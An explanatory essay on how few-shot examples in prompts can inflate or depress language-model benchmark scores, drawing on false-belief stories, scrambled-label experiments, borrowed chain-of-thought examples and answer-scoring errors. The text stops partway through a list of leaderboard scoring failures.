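# Few-shot examples and benchmark validity: what examples matched to the test category give away

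## What few-shot examples are and how they can distort a test

A benchmark for language models is a set of questions with known answers and a rule for scoring replies. Researchers give the questions to a model, count the correct replies, and treat the total as a measure of some ability, such as arithmetic, knowledge of law, or understanding of other people. Many benchmarks include a few solved questions, called few-shot examples, in the prompt (the text given to the model) before the question being scored. These examples can change a score a lot, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

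The vocabulary comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They tested the model "zero-shot", with an instruction and no examples, "one-shot", with a single example, and "few-shot", with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. The examples are part of the model's input and don't change its weights. Researchers call whatever the model gains from them in-context learning. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reprints the original illustration, in which the line "sea otter => loutre de mer" comes before "cheese =>" and the model has to complete the second line with the French word.

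### One story, asked three ways

Here is a complete zero-shot prompt.

> Read the story and answer the question.
>
> Story: Maya puts her notebook in the desk and goes out for lunch. While she is out, Tom moves the notebook to the shelf. Maya comes back to fetch it.
>
> Question: Where will Maya look for the notebook first?
>
> Answer:

The right answer is the desk, since Maya did not see the notebook move. The two-shot version of the prompt adds two solved stories before Maya's.

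> Read the story and answer the question.
>
> Story: Omar leaves his umbrella in the hall and goes upstairs. While he is upstairs, Lena moves the umbrella to the car. Omar comes down to get it.
>
> Question: Where will Omar look for the umbrella first?
>
> Answer: hall
>
> Story: Ines puts a cake in the fridge and leaves for work. While she is at work, Paul moves the cake to the cellar. Ines comes home and wants a slice.
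>
> Question: Where will Ines look for the cake first?
>
> Answer: fridge
>
> Story: Maya puts her notebook in the desk and goes out for lunch. While she is out, Tom moves the notebook to the shelf. Maya comes back to fetch it.
>
> Question: Where will Maya look for the notebook first?
>
> Answer:

A chain-of-thought example writes out reasoning steps before its answer. Omar's would read: "Omar left the umbrella in the hall. He was upstairs when Lena moved it, so he still thinks it is there. The answer is hall." *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method with arithmetic problems. Its example about a man buying tennis balls works through the sum before giving the answer, whereas the usual version gives only "The answer is 11." *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (Luo, Xu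 and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" was enough to get such steps without examples.

How much a model needs examples depends on its training. A base model has learned only to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. After the word "Answer:" it may produce a place or another story, because real documents continue in both ways. Developers turn a base model into an instruction-tuned one by training it further on many tasks, each written as an instruction, a question and an answer. Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, argue that examples steer a base model to the relevant part of what it absorbed in training, roughly as the instruction does for a tuned one. They illustrate this with the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", which the base version of Llama 3 70B completed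 with 12. The prompt conveys the rule (add the numbers, then add one) only through its examples.

Bonial and colleagues say that base models fail at reasoning tasks without examples. Examples seem less necessary for plain recall, since GPT-3, a base model, correctly answered 64.3% of the quiz questions in TriviaQA without examples and 71.2% with them. For an instruction-tuned model, the sentence "Answer with one word" can often set the format of the reply, so a benchmark designer who adds examples should have another reason for them.

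### What the story is supposed to measure

The notebook story is a test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. It comes from the Sally-Anne task in developmental psychology. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes a version in which Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and Anne hides it under the couch while Sally is out of the room. A child who can say both where the sandwich is and where Sally will wrongly look for it has distinguished the facts from Sally's false belief about them, which is why this is called a false-belief task.

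A reader who understood nothing about belief could still pass by naming whichever place the story mentions first. Researchers guard against this with control stories, which look like the test stories but have a different answer or do not need the tested ability. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025), a study of theory of mind in language models, pairs each moved-object story with three controls, in which the owner is present for the move, the owner learns of it, or nobody moves anything. Two stories in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) differ only in whether the owner of a ring leaves the room before someone moves it from box A to box B. In the control for the notebook story, Maya would eat lunch at her desk and watch Tom carry the notebook to the shelf. The right answer would then be the shelf, so naming the first place mentioned would fail.

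Hu and colleagues use a thought experiment to illustrate the problem with rules of this sort. Animals and children pass the "mirror test" if they see their reflection with a red dot on the forehead and reach for their own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. The robot would pass, but that wouldn't show that it recognises itself. The same worry applies now that language models can solve false-belief stories, which they once did poorly on. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) look inside two models to see how they solve these stories. They find machinery that also responds to photographs that no longer match the scene, which involve no mental states.

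Few-shot examples can weaken a test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability its makers say it measures. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", such as anxiety or intelligence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, applies the idea to models and defines construct validity by how far a score is evidence for claims about the thing of interest.

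On Cronbach and Meehl's account of construct validity, a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that tie it to other constructs and to things one can observe. A score measures theory of mind if it varies as theory of mind should, rising and falling with scores on related tests and staying the same when something irrelevant changes. On a rival account, which goes back to Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* and Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), the tester starts with the claim somebody wants to make from a score and checks whether the evidence supports inferring that claim from the score.

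Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, prefers the network account for language models because the inferential account offers little help in working out what a word like "reasoning" means. The existing networks describe human minds, however, and Freiesleben grants that abilities may be related differently in a model. The narrower problem of examples in prompts doesn't require choosing between the two accounts. A model that answers "desk" may be tracking what Maya believes or copying the pattern of the examples, and telling these apart requires other scores, above all on control stories.

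Few-shot examples such as Omar's umbrella and Ines's cake amount to a very short coaching session, and Cronbach and Meehl discuss what coaching shows about a test's validity. They borrow a distinction from the psychometrician Gulliksen. An intelligence test is sound if coaching that raises a pupil's score also improves the pupil's schoolwork, but it has poor validity if the schoolwork stays the same.

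### What an example can convey

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) separates what examples show about the kind of input, the set of answers, and the format from the pairing of each question with its right answer. Slightly finer distinctions are useful for judging a benchmark.

| What an example can convey | In the notebook prompt | Should the designer supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format: the outward form of an answer | One word, no explanation | Yes, where scoring depends on it |
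| The set of possible answers | Places named in the story | Usually, though the question can list them itself |
| How often each answer is right | The first-named place, two times out of two | No |
| A reasoning pattern | "He was upstairs when Lena moved it, so..." | Only if finding the pattern is no part of the test |
| Subject knowledge | None; in a chemistry test, a formula that the test question also needs | Not in a test of that knowledge |
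| A cue to use an ability the model already has | These are puzzles about what people have seen | Disputed |

The top and the middle of this table correspond to two kinds of leak. In a format leak, the examples show the model what form of answer gets credit. In an answer leak, they make the right answer guessable, for instance because all answers in a category are the same. The word "hall" after Omar's story causes both kinds of leak. It shows that a one-word answer is enough and, together with "fridge", that the correct answer is the first place named.

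A format leak can make a test more valid by removing an ambiguity that the test wasn't meant to measure. Brown and colleagues describe a clear case in LAMBADA, a benchmark in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Without examples, a language model can't tell that the passage ends after one word, so it gives some probability to longer continuations that are good English but score nothing. Examples that show a blank filled with one word remove the ambiguity about length, and GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% with no examples to 86.4% with several.

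An answer leak has no such defence, and it can occur even when the examples don't all share an answer. If the answer to three out of four is "no", the examples can bias a model towards "no" before it gets to the question. Order matters too, since Luo and colleagues report earlier work in which models favoured answers near the end of the prompt.

Reasoning patterns are harder to judge. Bonial and colleagues argue that when a person writes examples that lay out the relevant generalisation, the person has done the difficult part and the model only has to follow. This is a little too strict as a general rule. A schoolchild who has seen one long division worked through still has to divide new numbers, so a test of long division is still valid. In the notebook prompt, though, the step "he was upstairs when Lena moved it, so he still thinks it is there" is all the test measures. A model that imitates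 it may well be reasoning about Maya, but the score is no longer evidence that it would have thought to do so without the example.

That leaves the cue. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, give it a precise form under the name task recognition. A model that only recognises the task makes the same prediction whether or not it can see which example answer belongs to which example question:

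> P(answer | test question, example pairs) = P(answer | test question, example questions, example answers)

If the model responds the same way whether it sees the examples as matched pairs or sees the questions and answers as two separate sets, the examples have taught no new rule and have only brought out something it could already do. When the pairing does matter, as in the sum with the extra one, Pan and colleagues call it task learning. They concede that the line between the two cases is not sharp, because a model might be matching even a strange new rule to something it saw in training.

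The cue is useful for measuring what a model can do at its best. A designer should leave it out when testing whether the model would account for Maya's point of view unprompted, as it would have to in an ordinary conversation. Bonial and colleagues ask benchmark authors to state whether they mean to measure an ability that generalises or competence at a realistic task. Much of the disagreement over examples arises because authors don't state which they mean.

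### Choosing the examples

What an example gives away also depends on how it was chosen. The simplest method is to write or pick a set of examples once and use that fixed set for every test question. Wei and colleagues wrote eight arithmetic problems by hand and used them for four of their five arithmetic benchmarks. Because a fixed set never changes, it cannot carry information about the particular question that follows, though it can still carry information about the benchmark as a whole. For example, if every item in a benchmark is a false-belief story, a fixed set of false-belief stories matches every item.

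In random selection, the tester draws new examples for each question. Brown and colleagues drew theirs from each task's training set. Over many questions, random examples reveal how common each answer is in the training set but nothing about the question being asked, although any one draw may happen to help or mislead.

With similarity-based selection, a search program (a retriever) searches a collection of solved questions for those closest to the test question in wording or structure. Luo and colleagues formally define the aim as choosing the examples that maximise the probability of the correct answer. This is desirable in a product, but in a test it means that the score reflects both the model and the retriever. However, the retriever works from the test question, so the model could in principle have found the same hints there.

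Category-matched examples are few-shot examples from the same category as the test question, such as the same story type or school subject. Whoever picks them must already know the question's category, and the examples pass that information on to the model. Sometimes this does little harm to the test. A question about acids is obviously a chemistry question, and if the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters A to D, knowing the subject does not help anyone guess the letter. Matched examples might still supply a useful formula, but they do not reveal the answer.

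Category-matched examples can give away the answers in a false-belief test. Suppose a benchmark has 100 stories. In 50 of them, the owner doesn't see the object being moved, so the first-named place is right. In the other 50, the controls, the owner watches the move, so the second-named place is right. Now take a model with no grasp of belief, which chooses whichever place is in the same position as the answers in its examples. With a fixed pair of false-belief examples, it gets every false-belief story right and every control wrong, and scores 50%. With category-matched examples it scores 100%, even though the controls were included to catch such a model. The matched examples give away whether the owner saw the move, which the model was supposed to work out but which somebody had already worked out when sorting the stories.

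Matching the examples to the test category distorts a score more when the category predicts the answer well and isn't already obvious from the question. People outside the laboratory rarely sort their questions by type before asking them, so a score that relies on matched examples may be a poor guide to how the model does without them.

### Inflated scores and depressed scores

Dropping examples from benchmarks altogether can lead to the opposite error, in which a correct answer is marked wrong. Asked about Maya with no examples, a model may correctly reply, "She'll go back to where she left it," but a scoring program that searches for the word "desk" will reject the answer. Brown and colleagues called the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases in 2020, because even a person may not be able to tell from an instruction what form the answer should take. Hu and colleagues describe the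 two errors as being right for the wrong reasons and being wrong for the wrong reasons.

The seriousness of the second error depends on the scoring method. On multiple-choice questions, Brown and colleagues compared the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to the listed options, so badly formed replies were impossible. When a model writes freely, a program has to find the answer in the text, so the score also depends on the valid-answer rate, which is the share of replies that the program can read as an answer. Suppose a model replies to 100 stories without few-shot examples, the program can read 75 of the replies, and 69 of those are right. The published score is 69%. The model was right in 92% of the readable replies, but that figure may overstate its ability, because the unreadable replies may have come from the harder stories.

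Suppose that two category-matched examples raise the score from 69% to 92%. They may only have taught the model to reply in one word, in which case 92% is the fair figure. Or they may have taught it to name the first place in false-belief stories and the second in controls. They may also have done both, correcting the form of some replies and giving away the content of others. The scores would be the same in each case, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

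## Case 1: examples with scrambled answers

One way to test what a model gets from its examples is to corrupt them and score the model again. In 2022, Min, Lyu and colleagues did this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by replacing the correct answers in the examples with random ones. The scores hardly changed, though they should have dropped sharply if the models had learned each task from its solved questions.

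### The 2022 experiment

The experiment tested six models, from GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to GPT-3, with 175 billion. One, MetaICL, had extra training in using few-shot examples. The 26 datasets were 16 classification tasks, such as judging whether a piece of financial news is good or bad, and 10 multiple-choice tests. Each prompt contained either no examples, 16 examples with correct answers, or 16 examples with answers picked at random from the possible ones. For instance, the random pick changed the answer for a sentence about rising circulation revenue from "positive" to "neutral".

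The researchers scored each model in two ways. Direct scoring compares the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers after reading the question. Channel scoring compares the probabilities that the model gives to the question after reading each possible answer. Both methods consider only the listed answers, so a model can't lose marks for a badly worded reply.

Giving the examples random answers lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Some random answers are right by chance, about half of them when there are two possible answers, so Min and colleagues also tried examples whose answers were all wrong. With these, MetaICL kept 92% of its gain from examples in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of its gain in multiple choice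 but lost nearly 10 points in classification.

Part of the small loss came from changing how often each answer appeared, not from mismatching questions and answers. Picking answers evenly at random makes rare answers appear as often as common ones. When the researchers picked random answers at their true frequencies instead, the loss under channel scoring shrank from 1.9 points to 1.3 for MetaICL and from 5.0 to 3.5 for GPT-J. These models were using the examples to judge how often each answer is right.

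### Taking the examples apart

Min and colleagues removed other features of the examples on nine of the datasets to find out where the rest of the gain came from. The first two rows of this table compare the scores with those from examples that paired ordinary questions with random answers.

| Feature removed | What the examples contained instead | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of input | Random sentences from news articles in place of the questions | 3 to 16 points lower, except for MetaICL with direct scoring |
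| The set of possible answers | Random English words, such as "unanimity" and "wave", in place of the answers | 5 to 16 points lower with direct scoring, 0 to 2 with channel scoring |
| The question-and-answer format | Questions alone, or answers alone | Close to the score without examples, or worse |

The format mattered a lot. With direct scoring, MetaICL kept 95% of its gain in classification and 82% in multiple choice when its examples were random news sentences paired with random answers from the task's answer set. Such a prompt shows little about the task beyond the layout and the possible answers. MetaICL's special training makes it an extreme case, but a recent result also suggests that format matters. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion, gave a Mistral model 32 examples without answers, and the model did worse than with no examples.

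Two other variants nominally kept the format but may have effectively changed it. In one, all 16 examples repeated the test question, each with a random answer. This did much worse than most other kinds of example. The researchers suspected that a repeated question works like a divider between answers. In the other variant, every answer was the word "answer".

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, ran a harsher version of the constant-answer test, using a real answer from the task. Liu gave six base models with up to 8 billion parameters eight short descriptions labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog to classify, such as "barks, fetches sticks". The models preferred "dog" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples contained both labels equally. Random labels, which still show the model every possible answer, did little harm in Liu's tests, as in 2022.

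The models could still tell cats from dogs. Those that Liu tested without examples scored 90% to 100%. In one of them, Llama-3.2-1B, Liu could read the right answer from the middle layers nearly every time, before the later layers overrode it.

The same behaviour would have produced nearly perfect scores if the test descriptions had been of cats. Category-matched examples that share an answer give the model this advantage on every test question. However, Liu's evidence comes from small base models, and the effect was weaker in an instruction-tuned Llama model given the prompt in its usual chat format.

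### What the average hid

Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied that the small average loss concealed large differences between datasets. For each dataset they varied the share of correct answers in the examples and fitted a straight line:

> accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × percentage of examples with the correct answer

They call the slope, β₁, the sensitivity. A sensitivity of 0.5 means accuracy falls by half a point for each additional percentage point of examples with wrong answers. Across 17 classification datasets, the combined sensitivity was 0.309 in their main set-up, or a drop in accuracy of about 31 points from all-correct to all-wrong examples. Sensitivity on individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, the highest value being for a hate-speech dataset.

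Some datasets lowered the average because the models couldn't do the task even with correct examples, so scrambling the answers could hardly make them do worse. Kim and colleagues found that models struggled to do better than guessing on datasets with a sensitivity below 0.1. They also found that channel scoring, which Min and colleagues had used for many of their classification results, makes models less sensitive to wrong answers.

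Kim and colleagues also shuffled the correct answers among the examples in each prompt, so their full results allow a finer comparison. Shuffling breaks the pairing between inputs and answers but leaves each answer as common as before. The accuracies below, in per cent, are for GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters.

| Task | No examples | All correct | Shuffled | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
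| Hate speech | 89.5 | 85.0 | 89.5 | 13.2 |
| Film reviews | 74.5 | 88.3 | 84.3 | 70.7 |
| Financial news | 21.9 | 80.2 | 57.6 | 25.0 |
| Type of question | 21.2 | 67.4 | 36.2 | 34.8 |
| Medical question pairs | 49.5 | 51.9 | 49.9 | 49.3 |

The hate-speech row undermines the reply's most striking number, the drop to 13.2%. Shuffling the answers did no harm, so the drop must come mostly from the change in how often each answer appears. Kim and colleagues also report macro-F1, which gives each class equal weight however rare it is. It was only 47.2% with no examples or with shuffled ones. A model that gives the most common answer to every post would get that macro-F1 and an accuracy of 89.5%. When all the answers in the examples were wrong, the most common answer became rare in them, and the model stopped giving it.

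Kim and colleagues suspected this and repeated the test on four unbalanced datasets, making each answer equally common in the examples. Sensitivity fell, but it was still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J. The financial-news and question-type rows also show a real dependence on pairing, since shuffling the answers lowered scores there by 23 and 31 points.

Models differ as well. Kim and colleagues measured how much of the gain from examples depends on correct answers:

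> (accuracy with correct answers − accuracy with random answers) ÷ (accuracy with correct answers − accuracy without examples)

On film reviews, GPT-NeoX lost about 24% of the gain from examples when their answers were random. GPT-J lost the whole gain and more, scoring 53.6% with random answers against 75.5% with no examples. The general claim that correct answers don't matter is therefore too strong, even for the models of 2022.

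### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan and colleagues distinguish task recognition from task learning, which explains much of this disagreement. A model can still recognize the task from examples with random answers, but it can't learn a new rule from how the inputs and answers are paired.

To isolate learning, Pan and colleagues kept the pairings correct but replaced the answers with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols. They changed the code for every prompt, so a favourable review might be "1" in one prompt and "0" in the next, and a model could learn the code only from the examples. They tested three model families on 16 datasets. As the models grew and the number of examples rose, scores with coded answers climbed, while scores with random answers stayed roughly flat. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model did as well with the code as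 with ordinary correct answers. Most of the 2022 experiments had used 16 examples and models with at most 13 billion parameters, conditions under which models rely mostly on recognition.

Other researchers have tested whether models learn from the examples by consistently swapping the answers, labelling hateful posts harmless and harmless posts hateful. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that small models kept to the usual meanings of the labels, while large ones followed the examples. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model tested learned the swapped rule, including some with little more than a billion parameters, so the size threshold no longer looks very high.

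A low score can also be misleading when the examples have swapped answers. A model that learns the swapped rule from the examples and follows it perfectly gets every two-way question wrong by the original answer key.

If the examples only help a model recognise the task, its benchmark score reflects an ability it already had, but if the model learns from them, the score may reflect a shortcut, such as naming the first place in a story. Models that are better at learning from examples can pick up more from the same prompt, so a set of examples that was harmless for a small model in 2022 may give away answers to a larger one.

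Even in larger models, though, learning from examples doesn't always outweigh prior knowledge. Liu, Yu and He (2024), in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, asked GPT-4o to write rules for tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. When it wrote the rules from a single prompt, its best rules classified 68.6% of cases correctly on average, both with 30 examples and without any. On familiar tasks like these, examples can add little to what the model already knows.

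### Less familiar tasks

Min and colleagues expected their result to hold only for tasks that had already appeared in some form in the models' training. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) tested four models, including GPT-4o, on less familiar tasks, with up to 100 examples per prompt. The nine artificial tasks included deciding whether a string of digits has an even number of zeros and whether a route leads through a maze. Each model made 1.89 million predictions.

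Average accuracy peaked with 50 or 100 examples on seven of the nine tasks. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy started low, sometimes at zero, but nearly reached its level with the real instructions as the number of correct examples grew. Since the random words didn't describe the task, the models must have learned it from the examples. Accuracy fell, however, as the test questions became less like the examples.

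In the same experiments, format errors clearly lowered some scores. On one yes-or-no maze task, the models averaged 9% with two examples and no instructions, and 77% with 100 examples. Guessing would have scored about 50%. De Wynter attributes the worst scores largely to replies that the scoring program could not read, which means much of the gain came from learning to reply in a format it could read.

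De Wynter also gave GPT-4o examples whose answers were all "no". The model's average accuracy matched or exceeded its accuracy with ordinary examples, although it varied more. The collapse that Liu found in small base models evidently does not always occur.

### Tracking positions on a hidden map

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence here that examples can do more than set the form of an answer. Its puzzle hides a graph, a set of points joined by links, behind a list of fruit. In the simplest version, the graph is a four-by-four grid with a different fruit in each cell. Without seeing the grid, the model reads the names of the fruit that a random walk passes, one step at a time, and has to work out which fruit lies two steps to the right of another.

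Even the zero-shot prompt includes six solved pairs, such as "lime" and "cucumber", from the same grid, because "right" has no fixed meaning on an unseen map. A shot in this study is a complete extra puzzle with its own walk and solved pairs. The fruit occupy different cells in each puzzle, so the model can't copy the answer from an earlier one.

Extra puzzles improved the accuracy of three open Qwen3 models on all five map shapes tested. The puzzles helped even when their maps had a different shape from the one in the test question. Matsutani and colleagues then gave 0, 2, 8 and 32 extra puzzles to three models whose weights are not public, Gemini-3.8-Flash, Qwen3.7-Plus and GPT-6.1-Terra, and left them little or no room for written reasoning. These models also improved substantially, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% with 32 puzzles.

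The answer format can't explain much of this. The zero-shot prompt already showed the form of an answer six times, and the closed models also received a list of the permitted fruit. For the Qwen3 models, the researchers took the most probable fruit on the map as the answer. Correct answers in the examples also mattered, unlike in 2022. Replacing the answers in the extra puzzles with random fruit sharply reduced the Qwen3 models' accuracy.

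The researchers also checked a less impressive explanation, that extra puzzles could teach the model to rule out wrong answers without teaching it anything about maps. On the four-by-four grid, a fruit that appears in one of the six solved pairs is never the answer to the test question. Those pairs and the fruit in the question rule out 13 of the 16 fruit, so a model that uses this pattern can guess among the remaining three.

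To separate the two, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the walk in the test question, which destroys the map but leaves the trick usable. The Qwen3 models did almost as well as before, so much of their gain probably came from elimination. The closed models did clearly worse when the walk was shuffled. Models also picked the right fruit from the last three more often with extra puzzles than without, and more often than the one-in-three rate expected from guessing. The researchers conclude that elimination accounts for much but not all of the improvement.

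They also trained probes, simple programs that read information from a network's internal activity, on the open models. The probes recovered the map equally well with and without extra puzzles in the prompt. But erasing the map information generally did more damage, relative to a random erasure of the same size, when the prompt contained 16 puzzles than when it contained none. The models apparently computed the map in both cases but used it more when the prompt included examples. This is the disputed kind of help, in which examples cue a model to use something it already has. Here the cue worked less well when the examples had wrong answers.

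### What a scrambled-answer test can show

If a model's score holds up when the examples have random answers, the model didn't need correct pairings for that task and method of scoring. This doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. A model that classifies film reviews correctly after reading wrongly labelled ones must be getting the right answers from somewhere else, most plausibly from its training. Min and colleagues reached the same conclusion, arguing that models have more ability than their scores without examples suggest.

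A score that stays the same after the answers are scrambled doesn't show that the examples leak nothing about the test. Scrambled examples still show the answer format, and shuffling also preserves how often each answer appears. In *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), two audio models gave as many correctly formatted replies after shuffling as before, but they transcribed speech less accurately and recognized emotions about as well.

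A score may fall because the model needed the correct pairings, reacted to a change in how common each answer was, or learned a wrong rule from the scrambled examples. Liu's models gave the wrong label to dogs that they could identify without examples. A scrambled-answer test on a story benchmark therefore has to keep the answer frequencies fixed and include control stories before we can infer much about theory of mind from a lower score.

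## Case 2: reasoning examples borrowed from another subject

Another way to find out what examples convey is to take them from a different subject while keeping their answers correct. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave a model arithmetic problems preceded by chain-of-thought examples that answered commonsense questions, such as where people put their grapes just before checking out (in a grocery cart). Any gain in the arithmetic score from such examples can't come from their teaching arithmetic.

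### Commonsense examples for arithmetic problems

The model was text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. The seven borrowed examples came from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and most of them show reasoning by elimination. In one, the question is what people use to absorb extra ink, the reasoning is that "only blotters are used to absorb ink", and the answer is the letter E.

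The researchers placed these examples before the questions in two arithmetic tests. AQUA-RAT has 254 problems with five answer options each, so it shares the examples' format. MultiArith has 600 multi-step problems with numeric answers. Scores are percentages.

| Prompt | AQUA-RAT (letter) | MultiArith (number) |
|---|---|---|
| No examples, immediate answer | 22.4 | 17.7 |
| Commonsense examples with reasoning | 31.9 | 27.0 |
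| No examples, "Let's think step by step" | 33.5 | 78.7 |
| Matched arithmetic examples with reasoning | 39.0 | 88.2 |

The share of the gain that survives the change of subject is:

> (score with borrowed examples − score without examples) ÷ (score with matched examples − score without examples)

The gain from borrowed examples is 57% of the gain from matched examples on AQUA-RAT (9.5 ÷ 16.6) and 13% on MultiArith (9.3 ÷ 70.5). As a share of the gain from "Let's think step by step", it is 86% and 15%.

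Kojima and colleagues took this as support for the view, familiar from the random-label experiments in Case 1, that models mostly use examples to work out the format. But the evidence is weaker than the shares suggest, because in percentage points the borrowed examples helped almost equally on both tests. The shares differ because matched examples raised the score on MultiArith by about four times as many points as on the other test.

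The prompts without examples also specified the answer format. For AQUA-RAT they ended with "Among A through E, the answer is", and for MultiArith they asked for a number. So the borrowed examples can't have helped much by showing that the answer should be a letter. They may have led the model to compare the options in writing before choosing, which is useful in any multiple-choice test.

The paper prints one reply that the model gave to a MultiArith problem after seeing the borrowed examples. In the problem, Paige recycled 14 pounds of paper, her friends recycled 2, and they earned a point for every 4 pounds. The model replied in one sentence that they had earned 3 points, when the answer is 4. A scoring program can read that reply, so the fault was not its format but the lack of any visible working, even though all seven examples included reasoning before the answer.

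Other scores in the paper suggest that the gain came from reasoning step by step. Eight arithmetic examples that gave only answers raised the MultiArith score to just 33.8%. The sentence "Let's think step by step" raised it to 78.7% with no examples, while "Abrakadabra!" in the same position left it at 15.5%. A model could therefore get most of the gain from matched reasoning examples with a cue to reason and no arithmetic examples in its prompt.

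Scores were 5.5 points higher with matched examples than with that sentence on AQUA-RAT, and 9.5 points higher on MultiArith. Anything else the examples gave away, such as a method for this type of problem, probably accounts for no more than these differences. But the figures come from one run of one model, and the two tests differ in difficulty as well as in format. A cleaner experiment would have used the same problems in both formats.

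### Newer models with and without examples

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked whether reasoning examples still help newer models. They tested instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families, with half a billion to 72 billion parameters, and two older models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen-7B. The problems came from the test sets of GSM8K (1,319 grade-school word problems) and MATH (5,000 high-school competition problems). In every prompt, with or without examples, they instructed the model to reason step by step and to put its final answer in a box using the typesetting command \boxed.

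Examples seemed at first to help on GSM8K, but the standard scoring program took the last number in a reply as the answer. If a model correctly boxed 18 and then added that this was the price of 9 eggs, the program would read 9 and mark the reply wrong. Examples that end with "So the answer is 18" make this error less likely, because the model tends to stop after a sentence like that.

Cheng and colleagues changed the program so that it read the number in the box. The corrected score without examples was higher than any score with examples, but this comparison was unfair because they had corrected only the scores without examples. They then applied the new rule to every prompt and tried seven ways of choosing eight examples, including random choice and choosing the most complex ones. Most models still did at least as well without examples. Where examples did help the stronger models, the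 gain was often tiny. On GSM8K, two models gained about 0.2 points, or about three problems, from four or six complex examples.

Two tests with damaged examples support the same conclusion. Under the old scoring rule, scores fell as the researchers masked more of each example, but keeping only the phrase "So the answer is" still helped. When they masked everything, the gain disappeared. We would expect this if the examples were mainly showing the model how to finish a reply.

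The second test used examples in which half of the words and symbols were replaced with "XXX", all the words were shuffled, or every word was replaced. These changes did little harm in most cases, and the largest Qwen2.5 model sometimes did slightly better with half of the text missing. The prompt still contained a clear instruction and a complete test problem, which was apparently enough.

Cheng and colleagues' error counts suggest they go too far in concluding that strong models tend to ignore the examples. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B made 183 errors without examples and 182 with eight examples, but only 91 of those errors were on the same problems. The models always chose the most probable next word, so chance can't easily explain why so many of the errors differed. The examples changed the outcome on 183 problems, fixing 92 errors and introducing 91.

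### Why the gain shrank

By contrast, the weaker models (Llama 2 7B, Qwen-7B and the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2) all improved a good deal with examples, even under the corrected scoring rule, so the examples must have done more than make the answers easier to find. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen2.5 1.5B did best without examples, while the much larger Llama 2 7B did better with them.

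Cheng and colleagues suspect that newer models have seen so much step-by-step reasoning in training that they no longer need a demonstration. They compare this to a pupil who relies on worked examples at first and later manages without them. They don't test this explanation directly, but it fits the results from 2022, when a single sentence gave text-davinci-002 most of the benefit of matched examples. At least on school mathematics, an instruction now gives most models the help that examples gave older ones. In *simple evals*, its collection of benchmark programs, OpenAI calls few-shot prompts "carryovers from evaluating base models" and favours simple instructions without examples.

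The old examples may also have been too simple to teach strong models anything. To check this, Cheng and colleagues had two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1, write the solutions in the examples. These generally worked better than the traditional ones. On MATH, six examples by Qwen2.5-Max lifted the largest Qwen2.5 model above its score without examples, but in most cases the new examples helped little or not at all compared with using none. Good examples can apparently still help on harder problems, so it would be wrong to treat every few-shot gain in a modern model as an artefact of scoring.

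### Right answers marked wrong

A low score without examples can be misleading. Kojima and colleagues also tested text-davinci-002 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. Without examples, the model scored 12.7% when the prompt ended with "The answer (Yes or No) is" and 54.3% when it ended with "The answer is". Guessing would score about 50%, so the 12.7% most likely means that the scoring program found no "yes" or "no" in most of the replies. A researcher who saw only that score and then added examples could easily have reported a large gain in reasoning.

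Examples don't always prevent this error. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, used 1,324 of the hardest problems in MATH and put five solved examples before each. The examples ended with a fixed sentence that gave the final answer and added "I hope it is correct". A model that ended its reply in any other way generally got no credit.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company replaced the scoring program and rescored all 3,751 models on the leaderboard. The old program had failed in several ways:

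- It couldn't find answers outside the expected sentence. One rejected reply correctly ended by saying that the sum of an infinite series is 7/9.
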